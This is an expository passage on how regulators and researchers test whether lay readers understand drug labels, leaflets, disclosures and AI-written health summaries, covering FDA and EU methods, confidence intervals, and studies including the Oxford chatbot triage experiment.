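A man might know that a drug's label warns people with kidney disease not to take it, yet fail to apply the warning to his own mild kidney disease. The FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) covers studies that test whether people correctly apply a label to themselves. Participants read the label, say whether the drug is okay for them to use and explain why. Researchers then compare each decision with the person's medical history.

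The result depends heavily on which decisions the researchers count. In an invented example, 400 people read the label of a painkiller that is dangerous for people with kidney disease, and 40 of the 400 have the disease.

| | Drug is suitable | Drug is unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to take it | 342 | 16 |
| Chose not to take it | 18 | 24 |

The guidance suggests three possible measures, which give very different pictures of the same label:

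- Of all 400 people, 366 decided correctly (91.5%).
- Of the 358 who chose the drug, 342 could safely take it (95.5%).
- Of the 40 who should have avoided it, 24 did so (60%).

A company that reported only the first figure would seem to have a good label, even though two in five of the people at risk would have taken the drug. The FDA therefore wants the company to choose its main measure in advance, and suggests recruiting, when necessary, extra people who should not take the drug. A test of AI answers about chest pain would need the same precautions, because if nearly all the participants had harmless pain, a high overall score could hide frequent mistakes by the few who needed an ambulance.

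Some decisions that look wrong may be reasonable. The guidance gives the example of a 54-year-old who chooses a drug labelled for people of 55 and over. If the person knows the rule and will turn 55 within a month, researchers may count the choice as correct. They should define such exceptions before the study and record each one so that the FDA can check it. Otherwise a company could excuse enough mistakes to reach its target.

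### What people did with Opill

People who correctly choose to take a drug may still use it incorrectly, so the FDA may also need an actual-use study. Its review of Opill, a contraceptive pill, shows how hard such a study can be to interpret. The only hormone in Opill is a progestogen, and users need to take the pill at about the same time every day. Some people, including those who have had breast cancer, should not use it.

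In the company's study, about 880 people used the pill at home and recorded their doses in an electronic diary. They reported taking it on 92.5% of days, but nearly 30% reported taking more pills than the study had given them. In May 2023 the FDA's reviewers told its outside advisers that this overreporting cast doubt on the data. The reviewers also questioned whether consumers, especially adolescents and people with limited literacy, would follow the label.

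Faulty diary entries make it hard to know how many people took the pill correctly, though they don't show that people took it incorrectly. Self-reports also looked unreliable in the label trial by Wolf and colleagues.

The advisers nevertheless voted 17 to 0 that the benefits of selling Opill without a prescription outweighed the risks, and the FDA approved it in July 2023. This was a defensible judgement, because some buyers would otherwise use a less effective method or none, and even imperfect use of the pill might prevent more pregnancies. The reader studies gave the advisers evidence about likely mistakes, but they still had to weigh those mistakes against the harm of keeping the pill on prescription.

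### Web-assisted self-selection for rosuvastatin

Some decisions are too complicated for a printed label. Whether someone should take the statin rosuvastatin depends on their cholesterol, blood pressure, age, other illnesses and other medicines. Few people could combine these into an estimate of their risk of heart disease. AstraZeneca, which makes the brand Crestor, therefore had people enter the information in a web application, which told them whether they could use the drug, should ask a doctor first or should not use it.

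*Technology-Assisted Self-Selection of Candidates for Nonprescription Statin Therapy* (Nissen et al., 2021) tested the application on 500 people, and its result matched a clinician's assessment for 481 of them (96.2%). In the team's six-month study, published in 2024, 1,196 people used the application at home and could obtain the drug through it. Their first result matched the clinician's in 90.7% of cases, and their final use of the drug matched the clinician's assessment in 98.1%. Their LDL cholesterol, which statins are meant to lower, fell by 35.5% on average. Only about 4% of these participants had limited literacy, so the study is weak evidence of how well such people would manage.

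The software reduces how much a user has to understand. Someone who has never heard of a drug interaction can still get the right result by entering their medicines' names correctly. But users still have to understand the questions, so they might misread the form instead of the warning. A person who enters the wrong cholesterol figure could get a definite but unsafe result.

The FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024) changed the requirements for selling some drugs without a prescription. Previously, a drug could be sold this way only if its label alone gave consumers enough information. Now a company can add a condition, such as a questionnaire that the buyer must complete, to help people choose the drug correctly, use it correctly or both. The rule is relevant to AI because, when software administers the condition, whether the drug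 is safe to sell depends partly on what happens between the software and its user.

### How Europe tests package leaflets

In the EU, reader testing also covers prescription medicines. Since 2005, the leaflet in the package has had to reflect consultations with the kind of patients who will use it. The European Commission's 2009 readability guideline, which Kosovo's medicines agency, AKPPM (2025), makes available, explains how companies can meet this requirement. It accepts other methods, but describes one user test in detail:

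1. The company tries out its questions on about three to six people.
2. An interviewer tests a full-colour copy of the leaflet on ten readers, usually with 12 to 15 questions.
3. The company revises the leaflet and tests it on new readers until a group of ten does well enough.
4. Another ten people then read the final version, which makes 20 in total.

For each question, participants have to find the relevant passage and explain it in their own words. The Norwegian regulator DMP's *Readability testing and bridging* notes that a search of more than two minutes often counts as a failure. The questions should avoid the leaflet's wording, so that people can't answer by matching words, and follow a different order from the text. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists may not take part. The guideline recommends including people who find written information difficult.

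To pass, 90% of participants must find each piece of information, and 90% of those must understand it:

0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81

The guideline requires 16 of the 20 readers to find and understand the answer to each question. They don't have to be the same 16 people each time, but the company can't average the results across questions. If only 12 readers understand the maximum dose, the leaflet fails, even if all 20 know how to store the tablets. Rubrics that add up points for an AI answer don't set a minimum like this for each item.

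Companies often argue that testing a leaflet on readers is unnecessary. In the presentation *User test*, Sherwood, an assessor at the Swedish medicines regulator, answers several of their reasons. Some companies say that the leaflet follows the official template, but this is only a basic requirement. Others say that their medicine has been on sale for years without complaints, and Sherwood suggests that the leaflet may be so bad that nobody has read it. Still others rely on the doctor to explain everything, but a patient may forget the explanation or become pregnant later. An AI developer who treated a lack of complaints as evidence of safety would be making the second argument.

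The requirement appears to survive the EU's current pharmaceutical reform. Under Article 64(3) of the Council of the EU's compromise text (2026), leaflets must still reflect consultations with target patient groups. According to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), the European Parliament approved the reform on 25 November 2026. It enters into force on 23 December, and most provisions will apply from December 2028.

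Under the compromise text, member states may also replace paper leaflets with electronic ones, provided that patients can get a free printed copy on request. This could weaken the evidence from existing tests, because a warning that people found easily on paper may be much harder to find on a phone. Under the guideline, companies should test the leaflet with the same paper, colours and type size as the one in the package, because layout affects whether readers can find information.

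### What 20 readers can prove

Suppose 18 of 20 readers understand a warning. That is 90% of the sample, but the share of all readers who would understand it could be much lower. To allow for this, researchers calculate a confidence interval, a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result. The FDA counts a label as successful only if the lower end of the 95% interval is above the target.

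The exact lower bound, L, is the true rate at which a result of 18 or more out of 20 would occur only 2.5% of the time:

Σ (from k = 18 to 20) C(20, k) × Lᵏ × (1 − L)²⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.025

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k readers out of 20. The solution is about 0.68, so the result is compatible with nearly a third of all readers misunderstanding the warning. The table gives exact intervals for this and other results.

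| Readers correct | Share correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 56% to 94% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% |
| 270 of 300 | 90% | 86% to 93% |
| 281 of 300 | 93.7% | just over 90% to 96% |

Even a perfect result from 20 readers can't show that more than 90% of all readers would understand. If no one makes a mistake, the test needs at least 36 readers to show that. With 300 readers, at least 281 (about 94%) would have to answer correctly. The FDA's rule therefore gives companies a reason to recruit more people, since a larger sample lets them meet the same target with a lower percentage of correct answers.

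The European pass mark is much weaker evidence about any one message. If only 70% of all readers would understand a warning, there is still a 24% chance that at least 16 of the 20 test readers will. Repeating the rounds makes such a warning more likely to pass. If a company accepts eight correct answers out of ten, a warning that 70% of readers understand has a 38% chance of passing in one round, but a 76% chance of passing at least once in three, even if the revisions between rounds don't improve it. Requiring the final ten readers to be new provides some protection.

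For the leaflet as a whole, on the other hand, the rule can be strict. Imagine a leaflet with 15 questions, each of which 90% of all readers would answer correctly. Each question would then have about a 96% chance of passing. If the results were independent, the chance that all 15 passed would be:

0.957¹⁵ ≈ 0.52

So a fairly good leaflet could fail almost half the time. The real chance is probably lower, because readers who do well on one question tend to do well on others.

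Small rounds are better suited to finding faults. If a sentence misleads 30% of readers, there is a 97% chance that at least one person in a group of ten will misread it:

1 − 0.70¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

The interviewer can then ask that person what they thought the sentence meant. Their explanation may be enough to fix the sentence, and knowing whether the true rate of misunderstanding is 20% or 40% would add little. Paying for 300 readers at this stage would mostly produce more examples of the same misunderstanding, so the company would do better to revise the sentence and show it to another ten people.

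The FDA recommends qualitative research and pilot tests before the main comprehension study, so that a company finds obvious problems before it interviews hundreds of people. An AI developer could use small groups to improve how a chatbot explains test results, then a large sample to check whether enough readers understand the improved explanations. Even 300 readers would be too few to detect a rare but deadly misreading.

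### An experiment with mortgage forms

A pass mark doesn't show whether a different text would work better, but researchers can find out by giving different versions to comparable groups. Lacko and Pappalardo (2007), two economists at the US Federal Trade Commission, did this with loan documents in *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*. They interviewed 36 recent mortgage customers in depth, then tested 819 others with either the disclosure forms in use at the time or a prototype the economists had designed.

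The existing forms gave borrowers the information that federal rules required, but many borrowers could not use it. About a third of those who saw these forms could not identify the interest rate, and half could not identify the loan amount. Two thirds did not realise that they would have to pay a penalty for refinancing within two years. Nearly nine in ten could not work out the total up-front charges.

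Borrowers given the prototype answered 80% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 61% for those given the existing forms. The two groups presumably had similar financial knowledge, so this is strong evidence that the existing forms caused much of the misunderstanding. Borrowers with the prototype still got a fifth of the answers wrong, so the better version in a comparison might not be good enough for a decision as expensive as a mortgage.

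The experiment measured how well people understood hypothetical loans. Real borrowers have more time and can ask for help, but they may also face a salesperson who has reasons to draw attention away from the costs. An earlier experiment by the same economists suggests that disclosures can also affect choices. In 2004 they found that an accurate statement of how much a mortgage broker would earn led many people to choose a more expensive loan. The statement seems to have shifted their attention from the total cost to the broker's pay.

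Comparisons like these would be fairly easy to run with AI answers and wouldn't require anyone to agree on a pass mark first. A developer can have a chatbot explain the same loan in two ways and randomly assign each reader to one explanation.

### Why a chatbot is harder to test than a label

These methods are hard to apply to AI mainly because a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, and two people who ask the same question may get different explanations. With a label, once enough test readers have understood the text, every buyer gets the same words. Testing one chatbot answer on 300 readers provides good evidence about that answer but very little about the next one.

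A developer could instead give each of the 300 readers a different answer. If 270 of them (90%) understood what they read, the confidence interval would apply to the system's average over answers and readers like those in the test. But with only one reader per answer, the test can't show whether one reader in ten would misunderstand any given answer or a tenth of the answers would mislead everyone. The second problem might be easy to fix if someone could identify the bad answers. Testing each answer on several readers would help, but the same money would cover fewer answers.

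The questions are also harder to prepare for a chatbot. A drug company knows which messages are on its label and can write the answer key once, but the most important message in a chatbot's answer depends on who is asking and why. One person who asks about ibuprofen might need a warning about kidney disease, and another might need one about pregnancy, so experts would have to decide what each reader should have understood. Their work could be most of the cost of a large test.

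The FDA may ask for a new comprehension study after a substantial change to a label, such as a new warning. A new version of an AI model can change the wording of every answer at once. Under the European guideline, a company can sometimes rely on tests of a similar leaflet, such as one for a medicine of the same class with the same safety issues. To rely on tests of an older model's answers in the same way, a developer would need evidence that readers understood the old and new answers equally well.

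A chatbot could avoid some of these problems by using fixed, tested wording for the messages that are most dangerous to misunderstand, such as a child's dose of paracetamol or the signs of a heart attack, and writing only the rest of the answer itself. Researchers could test that wording as they would a label, but they would also need to check that readers still noticed and understood it inside a longer answer. The rosuvastatin application goes further by asking set questions and allowing only three possible results, but many people use a chatbot because their question doesn't fit a form.

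Unlike a label, a chatbot also lets a confused reader ask what a sentence means. A test that shows people a single reply and forbids further questions could therefore make the chatbot look worse than it is in ordinary use. The test could also make the chatbot look better than it is, if the researchers wrote a clear, complete question that a worried patient would not have thought to ask.

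## What comprehension tests of AI-written text have found

Because a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, most researchers who test lay readers on AI-written text use more fixed text, such as a summary of medical research or a rewritten legal document. In one large study, readers understood AI summaries less well than human ones, while in others AI rewriting improved comprehension. Much of this difference comes from what each team compared and how it tested readers.

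### What each kind of test can miss

Suppose a research summary says, "The drug lowered the risk of stroke but raised the risk of stomach bleeding, mainly in people over 75." Researchers could test comprehension of this sentence in several ways.

| Type of test | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Which risk did the drug raise? | Lucky guesses, and misreadings that are not among the options |
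| Free recall | Write down everything you remember. | Anything the reader understood but forgot or didn't bother to write |
| Applied scenario | Is bleeding a bigger worry for a woman of 80 than for a woman of 60? | Whether a wrong answer came from misreading or from poor reasoning |

Free-recall results also depend on how researchers score them. One method counts the words that a reader's account shares with the original text. If the text said that a drug lowered the risk of stroke and raised the risk of bleeding, a reader who reversed the two effects would still get a high score for using nearly all the same words.

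Any of these tests except recall can be open-book, with the text in view, or closed-book. An open-book test is closer to ordinary chatbot use, since the answer stays on the screen, but readers can sometimes find a matching phrase without understanding it. A closed-book test prevents this but also measures memory, which may be appropriate for instructions people follow hours later, such as when to take the next dose.

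The three main studies below mostly tested readers on what a text said. Drug label studies also test whether readers can apply the label to a case, so a good score in the three main studies is weaker evidence that readers would act safely.

### Equal ratings, unequal comprehension

A plain language summary explains research to people outside the field. *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) compared summaries by GPT-4 with ones written by people. For each of 50 biomedical abstracts that already had a human summary, GPT-4 wrote six more, each from a different prompt. One prompt set no goal, four asked for simplicity, informativeness, coherence and faithfulness to the source respectively, and the last asked for all four.

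The readers were 150 US workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. None had medical training, but about three quarters had at least a bachelor's degree. After reading a summary, they answered three multiple-choice questions about the study's motivation, methods and main results, and rated the summary. Then, with the summary out of view, they wrote down what they remembered.

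Readability formulas scored all six AI versions as easier to read than the human summaries, but people who read the human summaries answered significantly more of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Readers' ratings were mostly similar, and no AI version was rated significantly higher than the human summaries on any quality. The AI summaries written from the prompt for simplicity got the lowest ratings for simplicity.

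Recall scores did not confirm the advantage of the human summaries, and were slightly, though not significantly, higher for some AI versions. The paper's discussion cites recall as further evidence for the human summaries, but its results don't support this.

Data quality is another concern. Of 1,750 planned sets of responses, 1,346 were complete. For a stricter analysis, Guo and colleagues dropped anyone who failed a question about the text's main topic, along with the fastest and slowest quarters of the responses, which left 459 sets. The time limits alone would remove about half of the 1,346, so roughly a third of the rest must have failed the topic question. Removing the slowest quarter may also have excluded weak or especially careful readers.

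The comparison between human and AI summaries used all 1,346 sets, including those from inattentive workers. Careless answers would probably have hidden a real difference more often than they created a false one, so the result is still fairly credible. A more serious problem is that the questions may have suited the human summaries better. Another language model, LLaMA-3, wrote the questions, and the paper does not specify which version of each text LLaMA-3 was given. If it was given the human summary, some answers might have been easier to find there.

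Within the stricter set, readers who rated a summary higher tended to score better. A rating one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between raters, went with about four to five percentage points more accuracy, or about a seventh of a question on a three-question test. Ratings predicted individual scores but did not reflect the difference between human and AI summaries. One likely reason is that readers who concentrate find either version clearer and answer more questions correctly, while fluent writing can raise everyone's ratings without helping anyone answer.

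The researchers also tested ten automated metrics, several of which compare a summary's wording with that of a reference text. In the stricter set, only QAEval significantly predicted comprehension. QAEval generates questions from a reference text and checks whether a model can find the answers in the summary, so it is a kind of comprehension test with a machine as the reader. At least four other metrics also predicted comprehension in the full set, so they may have failed to do so in the stricter set partly because that set was small. Even QAEval had an effect of only about four percentage points per standard deviation.

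### Rewriting difficult texts

In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025), a team at Google tested whether AI could make difficult writing easier to understand without leaving anything out. One model rewrote a text, others graded the result for readability and for lost or distorted information, and another then revised the instructions. The team ran this cycle 824 times before choosing the final version.

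The researchers tested it with 4,563 people on 31 short texts from medicine, biology, law, finance, literature and technology. Participants had no background in the subject they read about. They were randomly assigned to read the original text, the simplified one or both, and to take an open-book or closed-book test. Each text had two questions with five options each.

In the open-book test, accuracy rose from 44.3% with the original texts to 48.2% with the simplified ones, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). The gain was 14.6 points for biomedical articles, 5.5 for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computer science, and 3.5 for law. In the closed-book test, accuracy was up to about nine points lower for both versions, but the gain from simplification was still roughly four points. Simplification therefore probably did more than help people search the page for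 an answer.

One biomedical passage about the liver suggests how rewriting can help. The original said that "alterations in hepatic and organ-related metabolic processes" lead towards chronic disease. The simplified version said that changes in how the body uses energy can change the liver's structure and lead to chronic liver disease. Accuracy on a question about the causes of chronic liver disease rose by 28 points.

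Even so, people who read the simplified texts got more than half of the answers wrong. Some of their correct answers were presumably guesses as well. If readers who don't know an answer choose at random among five options, the share who do know it is:

(observed accuracy − 0.20) / 0.80

This gives about 30% for the original texts and 35% for the simplified ones. The figures could be higher among people who want to understand a text, because these participants were paid survey-takers with a reason to finish quickly. But the results are a reason not to treat an improvement as proof that most readers now understand.

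Readers' confidence also rose, by 0.24 points on a five-point scale, and they rated the questions 0.33 points easier. Confidence increased for biology and literature too, where the researchers highlight no gain in accuracy. The scales for confidence and accuracy aren't comparable, so this doesn't prove that readers became overconfident. Guidroz and colleagues nevertheless conclude that confidence is a poor proxy for comprehension.

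An average gain can also hide worse results on particular questions. Readers of the simplified texts did worse on some questions, and the researchers could not tell whether this was due to chance or whether rewriting had distorted the information. For a text about a medicine, doing worse on one question about who should avoid it might matter more than doing better on several others.

Three pilot studies influenced the design. With long texts, the open-book test seemed to measure how well people could search instead of what they understood, so the team used short excerpts. They also dropped written answers because many were too brief to show what the participant had understood. Both choices made the test more reliable but less like reading a long chatbot answer and explaining it to a relative.

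### Summaries written for one reader

A chatbot can also adapt an explanation to the person reading it. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RELAY* with 50 lay people, using research reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Each person first read expert-written Cochrane summaries of three reviews. They then asked a GPT-5.2 chatbot at least three questions about each of three other reviews, and the system wrote them a new summary of each review from its abstract and the conversation.

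With the personalised summaries, average comprehension rose from 9.03 to 9.83 out of 12 (95% confidence interval for the gain 0.21 to 1.39). Twenty-seven people did better with them, 13 did worse and 10 scored the same. Readers also rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine qualities in the survey. But people's ratings were almost unrelated to their comprehension scores, with correlations between -0.08 and 0.08.

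Everyone read the expert summaries first, because the researchers thought that practice with the chatbot might help people with the expert summaries later. But this order means that practice with the test could explain some of the improvement. Scores did not rise steadily within either half of the study, which is some evidence against a practice effect. Randomizing the order would have given stronger evidence.

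Participants had a whole conversation about the topic before they read the new, personalised summary. That summary was also shorter, averaging 285 words instead of 398. The study therefore supports the combination of a conversation and a new summary, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from tailoring the text.

Five people's scores fell by more than one point, and the researchers read their conversations to find out why. In one, the chatbot emphasised that a treatment was recommended for children older than two. Asked on the test which age group raised safety concerns, the participant chose the older group, but the correct answer was children under two. The same mistake could be unsafe if a parent made it at home, even though the chatbot's statement was not entirely wrong. In another conversation, the chatbot described what healthy-eating programmes in childcare often include.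 The review had found little or no effect on children's diet or activity, but the participant chose answers that contradicted this.

These cases can't prove that the conversations caused the errors. All five people had scored highly on the expert summaries, so some decline was likely by chance.

In a separate automated test, Chan and colleagues also looked for invented content and bias in summaries that five models personalised using readers' survey profiles or past activity. A checker scored the explanations that models added to the source, from 0 for unsupported to 1 for fully supported. GPT-5.2 scored 0.64 without personalisation and 0.51 when it received a reader's profile as a list of facts. The checker compared each explanation with only five passages from medical papers, so some explanations scored as unsupported may have been true. Still, scores fell for all five models, which suggests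 a real risk that personalisation leads models to add unsupported content.

The evidence on bias is weaker. The checker looked for summaries that introduced or reinforced biased ideas about protected groups. It flagged 6.5% of the summaries from one small model, Qwen3-4B, when the profile was a first-person life story, but none from GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. When four medical annotators reviewed a sample, its result matched their majority judgment on only 60% of the summaries. Participants did not read the summaries in this test, so the test doesn't show whether invented or biased content misled anyone.

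### Why the results differ

The three studies addressed different questions. Guo and colleagues compared AI summaries with existing human-written texts for the public, while the Google team compared simplified texts with the difficult originals. An AI version can easily be clearer than a technical article but less clear than a good human summary of it.

Other comparisons with technical documents also favour AI text. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, readers answered 82.2% of questions correctly with reports simplified by ChatGPT, compared with 62.2% with the originals. Pathology reports, the type of document behind the "resection margins" misreading, had the smallest gain, from 51.3% to 61.2%, which was not statistically significant. In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional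 discharge letter*, adults recruited online had a median comprehension score of 4 with a GPT-4 letter and 2 with a conventional one.

An expert summary that is hard to read can be easy to improve on. In *Translating Legalese*, Ash, Kesari and colleagues (2024) gave 120 people summaries of US Supreme Court rulings. Legal professionals wrote some of them, which a readability formula placed at university level, and GPT-4 wrote others at a seventh-grade level. Readers correctly identified which side of an issue the court had favoured about 80% of the time with the AI summaries and roughly 70% with the professional ones. But guessing would have been right half the time, and the researchers had told GPT-4 to argue for the court's conclusion, which may have made the outcome more obvious.

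The closest comparison with Guo and colleagues' study is a randomised trial by Devane, Pope and colleagues (2026), *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews*, with 453 people in its main analysis. Readers of the AI-assisted summaries scored 88.9% on comprehension, and readers of the human ones scored 89.0%. According to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Which works better* (2025), health experts could revise each AI draft up to three times before a member of the public reviewed it. The experts corrected numerical errors before the trial began. Guo and colleagues describe no such editing of GPT-4's summaries.

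Editing may explain the different result, but the trial used only three reviews, and its questions may have been too easy to reveal a small difference. It also admitted only people who rated their own English reading at 7 or more out of 10. Experts judged that all the summaries met the trial's safety standards, which covered the risk of misinterpretation, but readers got about one answer in nine wrong.

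| Study | AI text | Compared with | Comprehension, AI text first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-4 summaries | Human summaries for the public | Significantly lower |
| Devane and colleagues | ChatGPT summaries revised by experts | Cochrane summaries | 88.9% and 89.0% |
| Chan and colleagues | GPT-5.2 conversation and summary | Cochrane summaries | 9.83 and 9.03 out of 12 |
| Ash and colleagues | GPT-4 summaries | Professional legal summaries | About 80% and 70% |
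| Guidroz and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrites | Original texts | 48.2% and 44.3% |

The percentages in different rows aren't comparable because the questions and readers differed. The model may matter too. The best result against good human summaries came from GPT-5.2, which is much newer than GPT-4, but that study also added a conversation. None of these teams tested an old and a new model on the same readers and questions, so we can't tell from their results how much better models have become at explaining things to lay people.

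### Readability formulas

Testing readers is slow and expensive, so researchers often use cheaper substitutes. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, a review of 38 studies, used ratings and readability scores as its main outcomes. Some researchers use simulated patients, but in *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*, the simulated patients overestimated how easily people could find information.

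The Flesch-Kincaid formula is among the most common substitutes. It estimates the US school grade a person needs to have reached to understand a text:

Grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The guaifenesin label described earlier, "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily", is one sentence with seven words and nine syllables:

0.39 × 7 + 11.8 × (9 / 7) − 15.59 ≈ 2.3

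By this measure a child in second grade, aged seven or eight, could understand the label. Yet about two thirds of the patients with low literacy counted out the wrong number of tablets for a day. The clearer version, "Take 2 tablets in the morning and 2 tablets in the evening", has 12 words and 16 syllables:

0.39 × 12 + 11.8 × (16 / 12) − 15.59 ≈ 4.8

The formula therefore rates the clearer instruction as more than two grades harder. It is meant for longer passages, and a single sentence is an extreme case, but it has the same weakness on a whole page. The formula counts words and syllables, so its score doesn't reflect that a reader has to multiply two numbers, or that "negative" has a special meaning in a pathology report.

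Different formulas can also give different results for the same text. In the trial by Devane and colleagues, the AI-assisted summaries were significantly easier on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, at 63 compared with 50 out of 100. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, which weighs the same two counts differently, showed no significant difference. Readers understood both sets of summaries equally well.

*Not too long do read* (2025) reports that very short AI summaries of scientific papers scored as harder to read than human summaries, and even harder than the original abstracts. Guo and colleagues found the opposite for longer summaries. A model that has to fit a whole paper into one line may fill that line with long technical words.

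Readability formulas can still be a useful first check. Ash and colleagues found that one of the two kinds of court summary scored as much more readable, and readers understood it better. A very poor score is a good reason to revise a text before showing it to anyone, but a good score is much weaker evidence that readers will understand it.

### The PEMAT and DISCERN checklists

Checklists can cover features that formulas ignore. The Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT), from the US health agency AHRQ, has a version for printed materials with 17 items on understandability and 7 on actionability. A rater marks each applicable item "agree" or "disagree", and the score is the percentage marked "agree".

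For one item, raters judge whether the material avoids making readers do calculations. A careful rater could therefore object to "two tablets twice daily", which is an advantage over Flesch-Kincaid. But if 12 understandability items applied to a leaflet and the rater agreed with the other 11, the leaflet would score 92% even if the calculation led many patients to take the wrong dose. Researchers often treat 70% as adequate.

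DISCERN is a set of 16 questions for judging written information about treatment choices. A rater scores the text from 1 to 5 on each question, including whether it identifies its sources, acknowledges uncertainty, describes the benefits and risks of each treatment, and explains what could happen without treatment. A rater using DISCERN could catch a chatbot answer that recommends surgery without mentioning any alternative.

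Neither checklist measures what readers understood or whether the medical facts are correct. An answer could describe the risks of every treatment and score well on DISCERN even if one of the risk figures was wrong. It could also correctly describe a side effect as "rare" and leave readers thinking that it affects nearly a fifth of patients. Both tools are better suited to finding omissions and obvious faults before a comprehension test than to replacing the test.

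### Asking readers whether they understood

Ratings of perceived understanding at least come from the intended readers. Seo, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations*, ran two experiments in Korea with 500 people each. The texts explained digital therapeutics (software that treats a health condition) for insomnia or nicotine dependence. Half of the participants read the manufacturer's explanation, and the others read a version that GPT-4o had simplified. Everyone rated their own understanding from 0 to 4 before and after reading.

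| Average perceived understanding | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Insomnia, simplified text | 1.29 | 1.61 |
| Insomnia, original text | 1.34 | 1.38 |
| Nicotine dependence, simplified text | 1.30 | 1.55 |
| Nicotine dependence, original text | 1.32 | 1.35 |

The simplified texts made people feel that they understood more, although the average ratings remained below the middle of the scale. The wording may not be the only reason, because the simplified versions also had clearer paragraphs and emphasised key points, while the originals were plain text. Seo and colleagues asked no factual questions, so the experiments can't show whether anyone actually understood more, and the researchers call for objective tests.

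Perceived and measured understanding sometimes improve together. In an experiment described in 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) substantially improved patient comprehension of discharge summaries* (2026), Kumar and colleagues gave people hospital discharge summaries, some of which GPT-4 had put into plain language. The plain versions raised perceived understanding and increased scores on a four-question test by 1.2 points. The benefit was larger for Black and Hispanic participants and for people who reported less health knowledge. But only 553 of the 1,039 people who enrolled finished. Those who dropped out were disproportionately Black or without a bachelor's degree, so the results are least certain for some of the readers who seemed to benefit most.

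Higher ratings went with better comprehension in that experiment, but in the one by Guo and colleagues, comprehension differed even though ratings were equal. A developer with only the ratings could not tell which situation applied.

Lay readers' ratings of how understandable a text is also don't show whether it is accurate. In *Simplifying radiology reports with large language models* (Proff, Salam and colleagues, 2026), 21 lay people rated how understandable they found 60 invented radiology reports and three AI versions of each. The originals averaged 1.5 out of 5, and the AI versions 4.1 to 4.4. Two radiologists then checked the AI versions for errors that could harm a patient, such as naming the wrong type of cancer. They found none in GPT-4o's reports, but at least one in 8.3% of Llama-3-70B's and 10% of Mixtral-8x22B's. Lay people had rated Llama's reports 4.3 and GPT-4o's 4.4, a difference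 that was not statistically significant.

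## What happens when lay people consult a chatbot and then decide

Comprehension tests usually give people a finished text, but someone who feels ill and consults a chatbot has to work out what to tell it, pick out what matters in its replies and then decide whether to see a doctor. Even a model that can give the right answer may fail to help at any of these points.

### The Oxford experiment

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested the whole sequence in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised them until they agreed which of five options was best for each: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.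 The scenarios included irrelevant details about the person's life, so participants had to decide which facts mattered.

Between August and October 2024, 1,298 UK adults responded to one or two scenarios each as if the illness were their own. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Everyone chose what care to seek, if any, and named the medical conditions behind the choice. Naming one condition from the doctors' list counted as correct.

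The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right disposition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group was better at naming relevant conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The control group and the chatbot users did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care. Across all four groups, 43% of these choices were right, and people tended to underestimate the urgency.

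The fall from 94.9% to about a third was in naming conditions. The disposition probably matters more for safety, because someone who calls an ambulance for a brain haemorrhage doesn't need to know what it is. Accuracy on dispositions fell much less, from an average of 56.3% to under 44.2%, and the fall was not statistically significant for Llama 3. Even if every participant had told the model everything and followed its advice, more than four in ten dispositions would have been wrong. Experts could have found those errors without recruiting any lay people.

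In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Rebecca Payne, the study's lead doctor, warns that asking a chatbot about symptoms "can be dangerous". Some of the conversations in the study support her warning. On average, though, the experiment shows that chatbots didn't help people make better decisions, not that they led to worse decisions than a search engine would have. Participants may not have noticed this lack of benefit, since those who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends or family for medical purposes.

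### Where the right condition got lost

Bean and colleagues also searched each conversation for the conditions the chatbot had mentioned. Their figures make it possible to estimate how much was lost before the chatbot named a relevant condition and how much afterwards. The last column is a minimum because it assumes that 34.5% of users named a relevant condition, when the true figures were lower.

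| | Model alone | Mentioned in conversation | Lost before the chatbot's suggestion | Lost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 29.0 points | at least 31.2 points |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 32.2 points | at least 32.5 points |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 17.6 points | at least 38.7 points |

Averaged over the three models, the same figures can be written as a product:

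0.949 × 0.72 × 0.50 ≈ 0.34

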